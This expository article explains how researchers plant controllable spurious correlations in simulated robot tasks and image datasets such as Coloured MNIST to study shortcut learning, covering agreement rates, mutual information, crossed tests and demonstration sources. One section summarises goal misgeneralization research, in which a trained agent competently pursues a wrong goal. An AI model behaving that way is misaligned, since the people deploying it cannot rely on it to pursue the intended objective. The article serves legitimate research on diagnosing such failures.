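# Controllable spurious correlations in simulated environments for studying shortcut learning

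## What is a shortcut, and why build one on purpose?

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a trained model to rely on a feature that only accompanied the right answer in its training data, instead of the features that determine the answer. The model scores well until that feature no longer accompanies the right answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave a general account of the problem, grouping failures that different fields had described separately, for example as dataset bias in computer vision or unintended cue learning in animal psychology. In one case, an image classifier recognised cows on pasture but missed them on a beach, because it had learned to use grass to identify cows. In another, a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays did badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance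 by a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was there.

The grass and the metal token got into the data by accident, but researchers also plant such features deliberately. They build a set of images, a game or a simulated robot task, choose how often an irrelevant feature agrees with the right answer, and train a model. Then they remove the correlation and test whether the model follows the irrelevant feature or still gives the right answer.

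### Two bowls and a backdrop

Suppose a simulated robot arm has one bowl on its left and one on its right, and must reach the bowl named in a written instruction. In nine of every ten training examples, the backdrop behind the table is blue when the instruction is "left" and red when it is "right". In the tenth, the colours are swapped.

The instruction and the positions of the bowls are the task-relevant factors, because changing either one changes the correct movement. The backdrop is a cue, a feature that doesn't affect the correct movement but may correlate with it in the training data. That correlation is spurious, meaning that it holds in training but can fail elsewhere. A policy (the program that turns what the robot sees and reads into movements) may learn to rely on the backdrop's colour instead of the instruction, which is called shortcut learning. To check for this, the experimenter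 runs a crossed test, with "left" in front of a red backdrop and "right" in front of a blue one. The training data includes many examples of both colours and both instructions, but few or none of these combinations. A policy that uses the instruction will reach the named bowl, while one that uses the backdrop will reach the other.

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) built something very close to this in the robot simulator RoboTwin 2.0. Their two-armed robot was instructed to place a cube on either a blue mat to the left or a red mat to the right. Across 400 training episodes, the background was always brown when the instruction was to use the left mat and white when it was to use the right.

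The problem has a compact formal statement, which Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, give in nearly these terms. Write u for the task-relevant factors, v for the cue and a for the action. The correct action depends only on u:

p(a | u, v) = p(a | u)

In the training data, however, u and v are dependent:

p_train(u, v) ≠ p_train(u) · p_train(v)

Together these two lines explain why the backdrop is worth anything to a learner. The probability of an action given the cue alone is

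p_train(a | v) = Σ_u p(a | u) · p_train(u | v)

If u and v were independent, the last term would reduce to p_train(u) and the sum would give the overall frequency of the action, so the backdrop would carry no information about which action is correct. With the nine-in-ten link and equal numbers of "left" and "right", a blue backdrop raises the probability that left is correct from one half to nine tenths. A policy that uses only the backdrop is therefore right 90% of the time in training. A policy that uses the instruction is always right, but the only training examples that favour it over the first policy are the counterexamples, the tenth in which the colour indicates the wrong bowl. If the link is perfect, there are no counterexamples and the two policies fit the training data equally well.

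Papers differ in how they use these terms. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*, define the spurious correlation as a dependence between the cue and the action, while Xing and colleagues start from the dependence between the cue and the relevant factors. Both dependences are present in the two-bowl scene. "Confounder" is more troublesome. In causal inference it means a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlated, but many machine-learning papers use it for the shortcut feature itself, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out.

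An ordinary test would not reveal the shortcut, because it scores the model on a randomly chosen held-out part of the data, where the backdrop also agrees with the instruction nine times in ten. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of stars and moons. In their training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules separate the two classes: shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). Testing a network on new images with the same layout can't show which rule it uses. When the researchers removed the link with location, a small fully connected network fell to random guessing, so it had learned location.

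In this toy example and others built on the same plan, the data alone do not determine which rule a model learns. A convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut, because its design makes location hard to use. The training images also do not mark shape as the intended rule. People sort the pictures by shape and expect a machine to do the same. In the two-bowl scene, the designer has to make that expectation explicit by deciding in advance that the instruction, not the wall, is the intended cue.

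### Three kinds of learner

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the recorded actions of an expert, which may be a program, a trained agent or a person. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, adjusts the policy to match the expert's action in each recorded scene as closely as possible. Because this training compares only actions, it does not penalise a policy that reaches the correct bowl by relying on the wall being blue.

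In reinforcement learning, the system acts in an environment, and training adjusts the system to collect as much of a given reward as possible. The system gathers its own experience, so it can try any movement of the arm, but it cannot try new pairings of backdrop and instruction because the environment sets those.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model. It maps camera images and a written instruction to actions. Its designers hope that the pretrained model already links words to things well enough for the instruction to steer the arm. But engineers commonly fine-tune VLAs on recorded demonstrations, so VLAs face the same difficulty as other imitation learners and can come to rely on a visual cue instead of the instruction.

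### Skill at the wrong task

A policy may fail a crossed test because it cannot do the task, in which case the arm stalls or the gripper closes on air. A policy that has learned a shortcut instead reaches smoothly for the wrong bowl. Both failures give a success rate of zero, so success rate alone cannot distinguish them.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a reinforcement learning agent that fails to do anything sensible in a new setting from one that keeps its abilities but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the distinction to any kind of learner and adds the condition that the model must be capable of the intended task in the test setting.

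Their main example shows both failures. An agent in a three-dimensional world earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a partner bot visits them in that order, so following the partner works. When the experimenters flip the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map. When they replace the partner with one that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent follows the new partner past every obstacle and loses reward at each wrong sphere. The second failure loses more reward, because an agent that is stuck or acting at random would usually end up with a reward of zero or one, whereas this agent is skilled enough to keep reaching wrong spheres.

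For robots, Gerigk and colleagues separate the two by reporting a shortcut rate alongside the success rate. The shortcut rate is the share of crossed episodes in which the policy attempts the task that the cue suggests. In the experiment with the two mats, they trained two policies on the same demonstrations: a small VLA called SmolVLA and a variant of it that uses an earlier vision-language model. With the familiar backgrounds, SmolVLA succeeded in 98% of episodes and the variant in 90%. With the backgrounds crossed, their success rates fell to 5% and 0%. The shortcut rate is needed to tell these failures apart, because the variant attempted the task the cue suggested in 100% of the crossed episodes and SmolVLA in none.

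SmolVLA's failure is hard to classify. The 98% suggests that it is competent, and it did not swap one task for the other. It may have begun the right task and failed to finish it, or done neither task. Xing and colleagues define shortcut learning broadly, as any case in which the policy's output depends on the irrelevant factors. SmolVLA meets that definition, because changing the background behind the same instruction ruined its performance. It does not meet the narrower definition, in which the cue has to replace the instruction. The shortcut rate measures only this narrower kind, so a policy with a rate of zero may still be affected by the cue.

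Designers can also build a test so that clumsiness is an unlikely explanation for failure. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) introduces a benchmark, BeTTER, whose instruction test uses only objects and locations that appeared in training, so the policy already has the movements it needs. One task asks the robot to grasp one of two objects, named either by position ("top", "bottom") or by colour ("red", "blue"). A VLA called GR00T-N1.6 grasped the correct object in every trial when the instruction gave a position, but in only 5% of trials when it gave a colour. Guessing would give 50%. The recorded movements suggest that the policy had linked the word "red" to moving down. In training, the word had gone with a downward movement, and the arm still moved down on that word after the red object had moved to the top.

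### What found data leave open

The cause of a shortcut can be hard to identify in an ordinary dataset. Xing and colleagues began by testing three robot policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million robot episodes from many separate collections. In simulation, they gave the policies the instruction "put the spoon on the towel", a task that appears in one of the collections. All three policies consistently went to pick up a coke can instead, a task that appears only in a different collection. This skilled behaviour on the wrong task is good evidence of a shortcut, but the researchers acknowledge that they could not pinpoint which correlations in the dataset the policies were exploiting.

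In found data the cue is usually unknown, as the survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) notes. It might be the table, the lighting, the camera angle or some mixture of them, and these tend to vary together. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested three families of tools that claim to explain a model's decisions. It found them ineffective when the user did not already know what to look for, especially when the cue was inconspicuous, such as a blurred background. One family also wrongly flagged models that did not use the cue. Adebayo and colleagues could establish this only because they had planted the cues themselves and so knew which models relied on them.

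The strength of the link is also unknown, because someone would have to identify the cue and label it in every example to count how often it agrees with the correct action.

The deeper difficulty is that nobody can replay a recorded scene with only the cue changed. A photograph of a cow on a beach also shows a different cow in different light, and was probably taken with a different camera. Any of these differences may have caused the classifier's error. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar problem in animal research, repeating a story from Nicholas Rawlins about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, which became clear once the experimenters controlled for smell and left the rest of the task unchanged.

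A simulator makes that kind of control routine. The experimenter can keep the bowls, their positions, the instruction and the starting pose the same, and change only the backdrop from blue to red. *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* (2022) applies the idea to about seven million rendered images, varying position, pose, size, lighting colour and background singly, in pairs or all at once, and recording the settings for each image. A robot simulator can also record the robot's behaviour. For a two-bowl task in another simulated benchmark, Gerigk and colleagues count an episode as a shortcut if the gripper is nearer to the wrong bowl when it first closes, a rule that a program can apply to thousands of episodes.

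A designer can also plant a cue without a simulator. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a physical robot that had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top of it. Both motions were equally common in the demonstrations, but each occurred more often with one background colour. On the white background, which had mostly appeared with horizontal pulls, the policy succeeded in 44% of trials. It often pulled horizontally from under a stacked book, which fell. Such experiments are slow, however, and chance differences between training runs are hard to rule out. Gerigk and colleagues trained one model per condition for their physical robot and three per condition in simulation. A simulator also makes it easy to change the strength of the link. A designer can regenerate the two-bowl demonstrations with the backdrop agreeing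 half the time, nine times in ten, or always, and train a fresh policy on each set.

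## How is the strength of the correlation set and measured?

The simplest way to control a planted correlation is to set the agreement rate, p, which is the share of training examples in which the cue points to the correct answer. The remaining share, 1 − p, are counterexamples. In the two-bowl scene p was 0.9, so if a program draws the colours at random, a thousand demonstrations contain 100 counterexamples, give or take ten or so. A designer who wants exactly 100 can fix the number in advance.

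A policy that uses only the backdrop is right whenever the backdrop agrees with the instruction, so its score equals the agreement rate of the data it is tested on, assuming the arm makes no movement errors. It scores p on data like the training data and 0.5 when the experimenter colours the backdrop at random. If the experimenter reverses the link, so that blue goes with "right" as often as it used to go with "left", the policy scores 1 − p. The two tasks should be equally frequent, because if nine in ten instructions were "left", a policy that always went left would score 90%.

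Some papers report a correlation coefficient instead. Code "left" and blue as +1, and "right" and red as −1. The product of the two codes is +1 with probability p and −1 with probability 1 − p, and since both codes have mean 0 and variance 1, the coefficient is the average of that product:

r = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Others report mutual information, the amount by which knowing the cue reduces uncertainty about the task. Before seeing the wall, an observer has one bit of uncertainty, the equivalent of a fair coin toss. After seeing it, the remaining uncertainty is

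H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

so the mutual information is 1 − H(p) bits.

| Agreement rate p | Cue-only score: training | Cue-only score: random cue | Cue-only score: reversed cue | Correlation 2p − 1 | Mutual information (bits) | Counterexamples in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 100 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 20 |
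| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Between p = 0.98 and p = 1, the correlation coefficient hardly moves, but the last 20 counterexamples disappear. The leftover uncertainty H(p) shows what that costs a learner. If training minimises the usual logarithmic loss, the best policy that uses only the backdrop has an average loss of H(p) bits per example, and this is all that the learner can still gain by using the instruction. The possible gain is 0.47 bits at p = 0.9, 0.14 bits at p = 0.98 and nothing at p = 1. (In reinforcement learning, the share of distinguishing levels, in which the intended goal and a correlated substitute call for different behaviour, plays the part of 1 − p.)

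Wu and colleagues apply this measure to the cue and the action, while Xing and colleagues apply it to the cue and the task-relevant factors. Both versions give 1 − H(p) in the two-bowl scene, but they differ when several instructions call for the same movement. If the backdrop varied only with the wording, blue for "reach left" and red for "go to the left bowl", the cue would be strongly linked to the instruction but not to the action.

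When there are more than two possible answers, a random cue agrees with the answer less than half the time. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) built a ten-class image task with agreement rates of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. A random cue agrees only 10% of the time in this task, so a rate of 0.5 is a substantial correlation, although the same rate means no correlation in the two-bowl scene.

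### Why a perfect link leaves the rule open

The two-bowl scene has four combinations of instruction and backdrop. At p = 1, training contains only two of them, "left" with blue and "right" with red. The correct actions for those two are known, but nothing in the data fixes what to do for "left" with red or "right" with blue. Each of those has two possible answers, so four rules fit the demonstrations perfectly:

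- follow the instruction;
- follow the backdrop;
- go left if either of them indicates left;
- go left only if both do.

More demonstrations don't help, because they repeat the same two combinations, and all four rules still have the same training loss. Which rule the trained policy learns must therefore depend on the learner, such as its architecture, starting weights, or pretraining.

The designer needs both kinds of counterexample, scenes with "left" in front of red and scenes with "right" in front of blue, to rule out every rule except following the instruction. If the designer adds only the first kind, the data rule out the backdrop rule, but "go left if either the instruction or the backdrop indicates left" still fits.

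The value of p affects how to interpret a failure. If a policy follows the wall after training at p = 0.9, it has learned a rule that was wrong in a tenth of its training examples. If it does so after training at p = 1, its behaviour shows which rule the learner tends to adopt when both fit the training data equally well.

### Coloured MNIST

In Coloured MNIST, the best-known image dataset of this kind, the shortcut (colour) predicts the training labels more accurately than the intended rule (digit shape). Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) introduced the dataset in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, building it from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits. They give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, and flip it with probability 0.25 to get the final label. They then flip a copy of the final label with a probability that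 depends on the environment (their word for a portion of the data with its own statistics), and colour the digit red if the result is 1 and green if it is 0. This second probability is 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment.

| | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a colour flip | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
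| Agreement rate of colour and final label | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Best accuracy from shape alone | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy from colour alone, using the training rule | 80% | 90% | 10% |

*Fishr* (2021) describes the dataset by these agreement rates, which are measured against the final, noisy label, instead of the flip rates. Colour agrees with the digit's true group 65% and 70% of the time in training and 30% of the time in the test.

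Label noise makes colour more predictive than shape in training. Without the noise, shape would predict every label and colour would add nothing, but the noise limits shape to 75% accuracy, while colour averages 85% over the two training environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to two bits, one for the digit's group and one for its colour, and derives the predictor that minimises average squared error. Both bits affect this predictor's confidence, but its decision follows colour whenever they disagree. It is therefore wrong 90% of the time in the test environment.

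Real networks came close to that. With ordinary training, which minimises average error over the pooled data, Arjovsky and colleagues got 87.4% accuracy on the training environments and 17.1% on the test environment. Colour alone gives at most 85% accuracy in training, and adding shape cannot raise that, so the network had probably also memorised some individual images. A network trained on greyscale versions scored 73.0% in the test, close to the ceiling of 75%, so the network trained on coloured images did not fail because shape was too hard to learn.

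Arjovsky and colleagues gave the two training environments different agreement rates to test invariant risk minimization, a training method that looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every environment. Shape meets this condition because it predicts the label equally well in both environments, while colour fails it because its agreement with the label changes from 80% to 90%. If a designer used a single agreement rate throughout, such a method would have no variation by which to tell colour from shape. Invariant risk minimization reached 66.9% accuracy in the test environment.

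In the two-bowl scene, the backdrop adds nothing once a policy knows the instruction, which is the condition p(a | u, v) = p(a | u) from the formal definition. In Coloured MNIST, the colour is set from the label after noise is added, so it carries information about which labels were flipped that the shape does not. The agreement rates don't show this difference. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) compared the original Coloured MNIST with a variant that creates the correlation through selection bias, by controlling which examples enter the dataset. Ordinary training did badly on the original however much data it had, but did about as well as invariant risk minimization on the variant. The two-bowl scene with p below 1 resembles the variant, because the instruction is the better predictor and minimizing the loss favours using it. A failure on Coloured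 MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a robot policy would fail at the same agreement rate.

Accuracy can also hide the influence of a cue. Kamath and colleagues give a second example, with less label noise, in which shape predicts the label correctly 90% of the time and colour does so 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments. The error-minimising predictor always decides by shape, so it stays 90% accurate even after the link with colour reverses. It would seem to ignore colour if only accuracy were measured. But its output, where 1 is full confidence, is 0.94 when colour agrees with shape and 0.45 when it disagrees. Its loss rises from about 0.15 in training to 0.28 in the reversed test, while the loss of a predictor that uses only shape stays at 0.18.

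### Overlap between sub-datasets

A single agreement rate works when the cue and the task have two values each, but robot datasets have many object positions and camera viewpoints, and often come from several laboratories. Suppose one laboratory films bowls on the left half of a table from the front, and another films bowls on the right half from the side. The exact position and camera angle may be unrelated within each laboratory's data, but they are correlated in the pooled data because each reveals which laboratory the episode came from. The designer can control this correlation by changing how varied each sub-dataset is and how much the sub-datasets have in common.

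Xing and colleagues measure the result with normalised mutual information:

Ī(u, v) = 2 I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

Here u is the task-relevant factor (position), v is the cue (viewpoint), I is their mutual information, and H is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable in bits. The value is 0 when u and v are independent and 1 when each determines the other. In the two-bowl scene, both entropies are 1 bit and the formula again gives 1 − H(p).

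They then take two sub-datasets of equal size, assume that u and v are independent within each, and suppose that the sub-datasets share no positions and no viewpoints. In that case

Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of the four entropies within the sub-datasets: position in the first, position in the second, viewpoint in the first, viewpoint in the second. The proof is short. The entropy of position in the pooled data is the average of its entropies within the two sub-datasets plus one bit, for the question of which sub-dataset the episode belongs to. The same holds for viewpoint. The mutual information is exactly that shared bit, because viewpoint reveals the sub-dataset and, within it, nothing more about position. Hence

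Ī = 2 · 1 / (C/2 + 2) = 4 / (C + 4)

If each sub-dataset has one position and one viewpoint, as in the two-bowl scene at p = 1, all four entropies are 0, so C = 0 and Ī = 1. If each has two equally likely positions and two equally likely viewpoints, all four entropies are 1 bit, so C = 4 and Ī = 0.5.

At Ī = 0.5, the data still contain no viewpoint from one sub-dataset paired with a position from the other. In the two-bowl scene, the same value corresponds to an agreement rate of about 0.89, and therefore to some 110 counterexamples per thousand demonstrations, whereas the disjoint sub-datasets have none. The cue is less useful, however, because viewpoint now only narrows the position from four possibilities to two, and the policy has to look at the scene to choose between them.

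The formula gives the same result in a quite different case. If each sub-dataset has a single position and four equally likely viewpoints, C is again 4 and Ī is again 0.5, although viewpoint now determines position completely. Seeing the bowl doesn't help the policy, which only has more viewpoints to learn.

That can still make a difference, as Hidayat (2026) found with image classifiers in *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Hidayat placed black silhouettes of MNIST digits on photographs and gave each of the ten digits its own set of N background photographs. The background always determined the digit, so the agreement rate was 1 for every N. When the backgrounds were reassigned among the digits at test time, a small convolutional network classified 37.5% of images correctly after training with N =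 4, 71.3% with N = 8 and over 91% with N = 32. With the digit as u and the photograph as v, the normalised mutual information for those three values of N is about 0.77, 0.69 and 0.57, so it fell along with this network's reliance on the cue while the agreement rate stayed the same. Reliance also varied between networks with the same N. Two larger networks trained with N = 8 classified only 13.0% and 26.6% of images correctly, perhaps because they had more capacity to memorise which background went with which digit.

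Xing and colleagues extend their result to sub-datasets that share some values. Write K for the total probability that the two sub-datasets give to shared positions and shared viewpoints, which ranges from 0 to 4. Their bound is

Ī(u, v) ≤ (4 − K) / (C + 4 − K)

The bound shrinks as the overlap between sub-datasets grows, reaching 0 when they share everything. The resulting advice is to collect data with common objects and viewpoints across laboratories, which is sensible given that Xing and colleagues found only 165 overlapping tasks among the 182,158 in Open X-Embodiment. Their simulated experiments vary the spread of viewpoints and the distance between sub-datasets.

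However, the bound does not always hold. Suppose both sub-datasets contain the same two positions and the same two viewpoints, chosen independently within each sub-dataset. The first uses "left" 90% of the time and "front" 90% of the time, and the second uses each 10% of the time. The sub-datasets share every value, so K = 4 and the bound is 0. Yet in the pooled data, "left" goes with "front" and "right" with "side" in 82% of episodes, which gives Ī ≈ 0.32. The proof assumes that because position and viewpoint are independent within each sub-dataset, they are also independent in the pooled data wherever the sub-datasets overlap, but mixing two such datasets can create a correlation that neither has. The bound does hold if every shared value is equally common in both sub-datasets, so laboratories should match how often they use each viewpoint and position, as well as which ones they use.

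More variety within a sub-dataset can also raise the correlation if it links the factors. Ten tasks filmed from ten viewpoints have more entropy than ten tasks filmed from one, but if each task has its own viewpoint, position and viewpoint determine each other and Ī returns to 1.

### Breaking the link at test time

An experimenter can break the link in several ways.

The mildest test is to randomise the cue. Dembinsky and colleagues put pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and used a coloured square, a type of background or an overall colour cast as the cue. They tested each model once with the training correlation and once with the cue assigned at random. As the agreement rate in training rose, accuracy went up on the first test and down on the second, most of all for the square and the colour cast. The gap between the two scores is a simple measure of how much a model relies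 on the cue. Judged by the first score alone, the models would have seemed to be improving.

A randomised cue still agrees with the task in some episodes, which reduces the measured effect of the shortcut. Suppose a competent policy for the two-bowl scene follows the backdrop in a share s of episodes and the instruction in the rest. With a random backdrop, it scores 1 − s/2, because half of its backdrop-driven choices are right. In a fully crossed test, where every episode is a counterexample, it scores 1 − s. The crossed test also distinguishes a policy that always follows the backdrop, which scores 0, from one that guesses, which scores 0.5. With a random backdrop, both score 0.5 overall, although scoring the agreeing and disagreeing episodes separately would distinguish them.

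When p is high, a reversed test such as the one in Coloured MNIST is almost fully crossed. Colour agrees with the label in 10% of the Coloured MNIST test images, so a network relying on colour alone would score 10%. That score, rather than zero, is the baseline for the 17.1% result.

Replacing the familiar cue with one the policy has never seen, such as a green wall, both removes the correlation and introduces something new. If the policy then fails, it may have depended on the blue and red walls, or it may use the instruction perfectly well and be thrown off by unfamiliar scenery. If it succeeds, it might still go to the wrong bowl when the blue wall returns. Hidayat ran both kinds of test on the same models. With four backgrounds per digit, an ensemble of eight networks with averaged predictions scored 42.1% on familiar backgrounds with the pairings shuffled and 67.6% on backgrounds it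 had never seen. A misleading cue apparently did more harm than an unfamiliar one. If he had tested only on unseen backgrounds, he would have underestimated how strongly the ensemble relied on the cue.

Dembinsky and colleagues also test the model on images that contain only the clothing and on images that contain only the cue, then subtract the cue-only accuracy from the clothing-only accuracy. A negative result means the model is more accurate with the cue alone. Like the green wall, these images look unlike anything in training, so the same objection applies.

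### The shortcut rate

The shortcut rate is the share of crossed episodes in which the policy attempts the task associated with the cue. It distinguishes an arm that reaches for the wrong bowl from one that knocks over the right bowl. The success rate is still needed, because a policy that never moves has a shortcut rate of zero.

Computing the rate requires judging which task the policy was attempting. Gerigk and colleagues use their gripper rule for this, while Xing and colleagues have people watch videos of every trial and give 1 for a clear attempt at the cue's task, 0.5 for hesitation or a movement somewhere between the two, and 0 for an attempt at the instructed task, whether or not it succeeds. People can recognise a hesitant reach that a simple rule would misclassify. But averaging the scores loses some of that detail, because a policy that hesitates in every trial gets the same 0.5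 as one that clearly attempts the cue's task in half the trials and the instructed task in the rest.

For a classifier no such judgement is needed, because each prediction either matches the cue or doesn't. Hidayat calls the share of predictions that match the cue the background-follow rate. With eight backgrounds per digit, it was 26.9% for single networks and 16.3% for ensembles of eight, while accuracy on the same test rose from 71.3% to 88.4%. The ensemble's two figures add up to 104.7%, and an answer can count towards both only if the background points to the correct digit, so at least 4.7% of the shuffled test images must have kept a matching background. A network that never used the background would still count as following it when it classified those images correctly.

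## Where do the correct actions come from?

Every training scene needs a correct action. In a built environment it comes from an expert policy, whose actions the designer takes as correct. For the two-bowl scene, a designer with a scripted expert could produce each demonstration like this:

1. Draw the task-relevant factors: the instruction, "left" or "right" with equal probability, and the exact positions of the bowls.
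2. Draw the backdrop given the instruction, so that the two agree with probability p.
3. Render the scene as the robot's camera would show it.
4. Give the expert the instruction and the bowl positions, but not the backdrop, and let it move the arm.
5. Store the image, the instruction and the expert's action at every time step.
6. Return the simulator to its starting state, change only the backdrop, render again and run the expert a second time. Its actions should be identical.

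Step 4 is meant to ensure that p(a | u, v) = p(a | u), and step 6 tests whether it does. Both runs need the same random seed, because many motion planners search by random sampling and can return different paths for the same scene. The second run also gives the designer a matched scene with a known correct action. If the first backdrop agreed with the instruction, the second disagrees with it, and the designer can save that second scene for the crossed test.

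### Scripts, trained agents, people and solvers

Scripts are the most common source of demonstrations among the 13 robot benchmarks that Wilcox, Chang and colleagues list in *MESA*. Seven use scripts, four use people, and two use a program that adapts human recordings to new scenes. RoboTwin 2.0, the simulator in the experiment with the two mats, is in the scripted group.

*RLBench* (James, Ma and colleagues, 2019) provides 100 simulated tasks with scripted experts. Whoever designs a task places waypoints in the scene, and a motion planner computes an arm movement through them. After that, each new demonstration takes only computing time. The planner sometimes finds no path, so RLBench includes a tool that attempts several demonstrations of a new task and accepts the task only if planning rarely fails. Scripts also limit the choice of tasks. For example, one of the two planners in *BulletArm*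 (2022) works only for pick-and-place tasks in which the robot arranges objects in a specific way.

Reinforcement learning can produce an expert without a script, but it needs a suitable reward and computing time for training. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2026) used agents trained this way for 34 of its 90 simulated memory tasks and motion planners for the other 56. A trained agent can be unreliable or have learned a shortcut of its own. The benchmark's experts have a 100% success rate, but Cherepanov and colleagues note that they kept only the successful episodes, so the experts could still be unreliable.

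Human experts can demonstrate tasks that nobody has scripted, but doing so takes their time. In *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), people steered a simulated arm with a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller for three-dimensional movement, and recorded 50 demonstrations for each of 130 tasks. People also pause during demonstrations, and according to *OpenVLA* (2024), which introduced a VLA of that name, time steps without movement must be removed from the data because the policy otherwise learns to imitate them and freezes.

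Recorded actions can fail on playback too. When the OpenVLA researchers replayed 2,000 LIBERO demonstrations in the simulator, 307 did not complete the task. In a similar replay for *La-JEPA* (2026), 223 of 2,000 failed. If both teams used the same 2,000, at least 84 demonstrations failed in one replay and succeeded in the other, so a failed replay doesn't necessarily mean the person made a mistake. The longest tasks did worst in the OpenVLA replay and in *Same Weights, Different Robot* (2026), where 7 of 30 demonstrations failed. This may be because small differences accumulate over time. A designer can avoid the problem by storing the simulator's full state at every step and rendering from those states.

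*MimicGen* (2023) combines people and scripts. The program cuts a human demonstration into segments, each tied to one object, and keeps the gripper's pose relative to that object. If the object had pose T_o and the gripper pose T_e in the recording, and the object has pose T_o′ in a new scene, the gripper goes to

T_e′ = T_o′ T_o⁻¹ T_e

Wilcox and colleagues report generating more than 50,000 demonstrations from about 200 human ones. The adapted movements can be clumsy because the gripper may first travel to a distant point where the transformed segment begins. The later version of their paper, *MESA* (2026), describes a correction, without which the average movement was about a quarter longer.

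An exact solver can compute the best possible return in a small enough environment. For a maze level, it can treat the squares as a graph and find the shortest routes. A solver needs no training, and its answers are correct as long as its description of the game is right. But it has to cover every state, which is impractical for a robot arm with continuous joint angles.

### Experts that react to the cue

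The person steering the arm can see the backdrop, and if they notice that blue usually means "left", they may start moving before reading the instruction. On a counterexample, they then set off the wrong way and turn back, and a policy trained on that recording learns to choose its first movement from the backdrop's color.

The two-run check cannot catch this, because nobody makes exactly the same movement twice. The designer can instead record every demonstration in front of a grey wall and add the colours later by rendering the episodes again. OpenVLA re-rendered LIBERO's recordings to get larger images, and the same technique can change the colour of a backdrop.

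Programs can react to the cue as well. A motion planner doesn't use colour, but if the blue and red walls are separate objects and one stands slightly nearer the table, the planner may steer around it. An agent trained on camera images may have learned to use the wall directly. The two-run check works in these cases, but it should compare actions as well as outcomes, because an expert that reaches the correct bowl by a different path in front of each wall still teaches the learner to respond to the wall.

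### Cues that alter the physics

Changing the colour of a wall should never change the expert's action, but changing the weight of a bowl might. *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh et al., 2024) adds 14 adjustable factors to 20 RLBench tasks. Some affect only the image, such as the table's colour and texture, the colour of the light and the camera's pose. Friction and mass affect the physics. Object size affects both, and distractor objects can too, because they can block the arm's path.

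Pumacay and colleagues assume that the correct action for a given input stays the same when these factors change. That is a safe assumption for wall texture. When an object's size changes, the gripper needs a different path, so the benchmark rescales the waypoints or moves them in proportion. The assumption can still hold, because the camera shows the new size. Mass is harder because two identical images may require different amounts of force. The correct action given the image then depends on how often the designer uses each mass.

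A designer who wants to use size or mass as a cue therefore has to check that it doesn't affect the correct action. If the expert acts differently when the size or mass changes, the designer can replay the old actions in the changed scene. If they still succeed, the expert didn't need to react, and the designer should fix the expert. If they fail, the factor is task-relevant over that range. A narrower range may help. For example, Pumacay and colleagues vary the size of the manipulated object by up to 25% in a basketball task but only 5% in a hockey task.

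Software can also change the physics. According to *La-JEPA*, in one LIBERO task, a bowl that should rest on a ramekin comes off it when the scene resets under a newer version of the physics engine. A designer who generates blue-wall scenes with one version and red-wall scenes with another could accidentally correlate wall color with the physics.

### Experts that know more than the learner

Experts that read the simulator's state often have privileged information, meaning facts that the learner's camera doesn't show. Suppose the instruction in the two-bowl scene is "reach the bowl with the coin in it". The expert reads the coin's position from the simulator, but the learner's camera doesn't show the inside of either bowl. If the backdrop matches the coin's position nine times in ten, the learner's best available policy is to follow the backdrop, because it has no other evidence of where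 the coin is. A crossed test would record this as a shortcut, although the learner had no task-relevant factor to use instead.

This is confounding in the causal sense, as Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show with a game of two boxes. One box holds a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. The expert knows which is which and always opens the box with the prize. A model trained on records of the expert's choices and their results, but not told where the prize is, learns that opening either box always yields the prize:

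P(prize | a) = 1

If the model now chooses a box itself, its choice carries no information about the prize. The correct prediction treats the choice as an intervention, written do(a), and averages over the two possible positions θ of the prize:

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) · P(θ) = 1/2

The prize's position is the confounder, because it determines both what the expert did and what the expert found.

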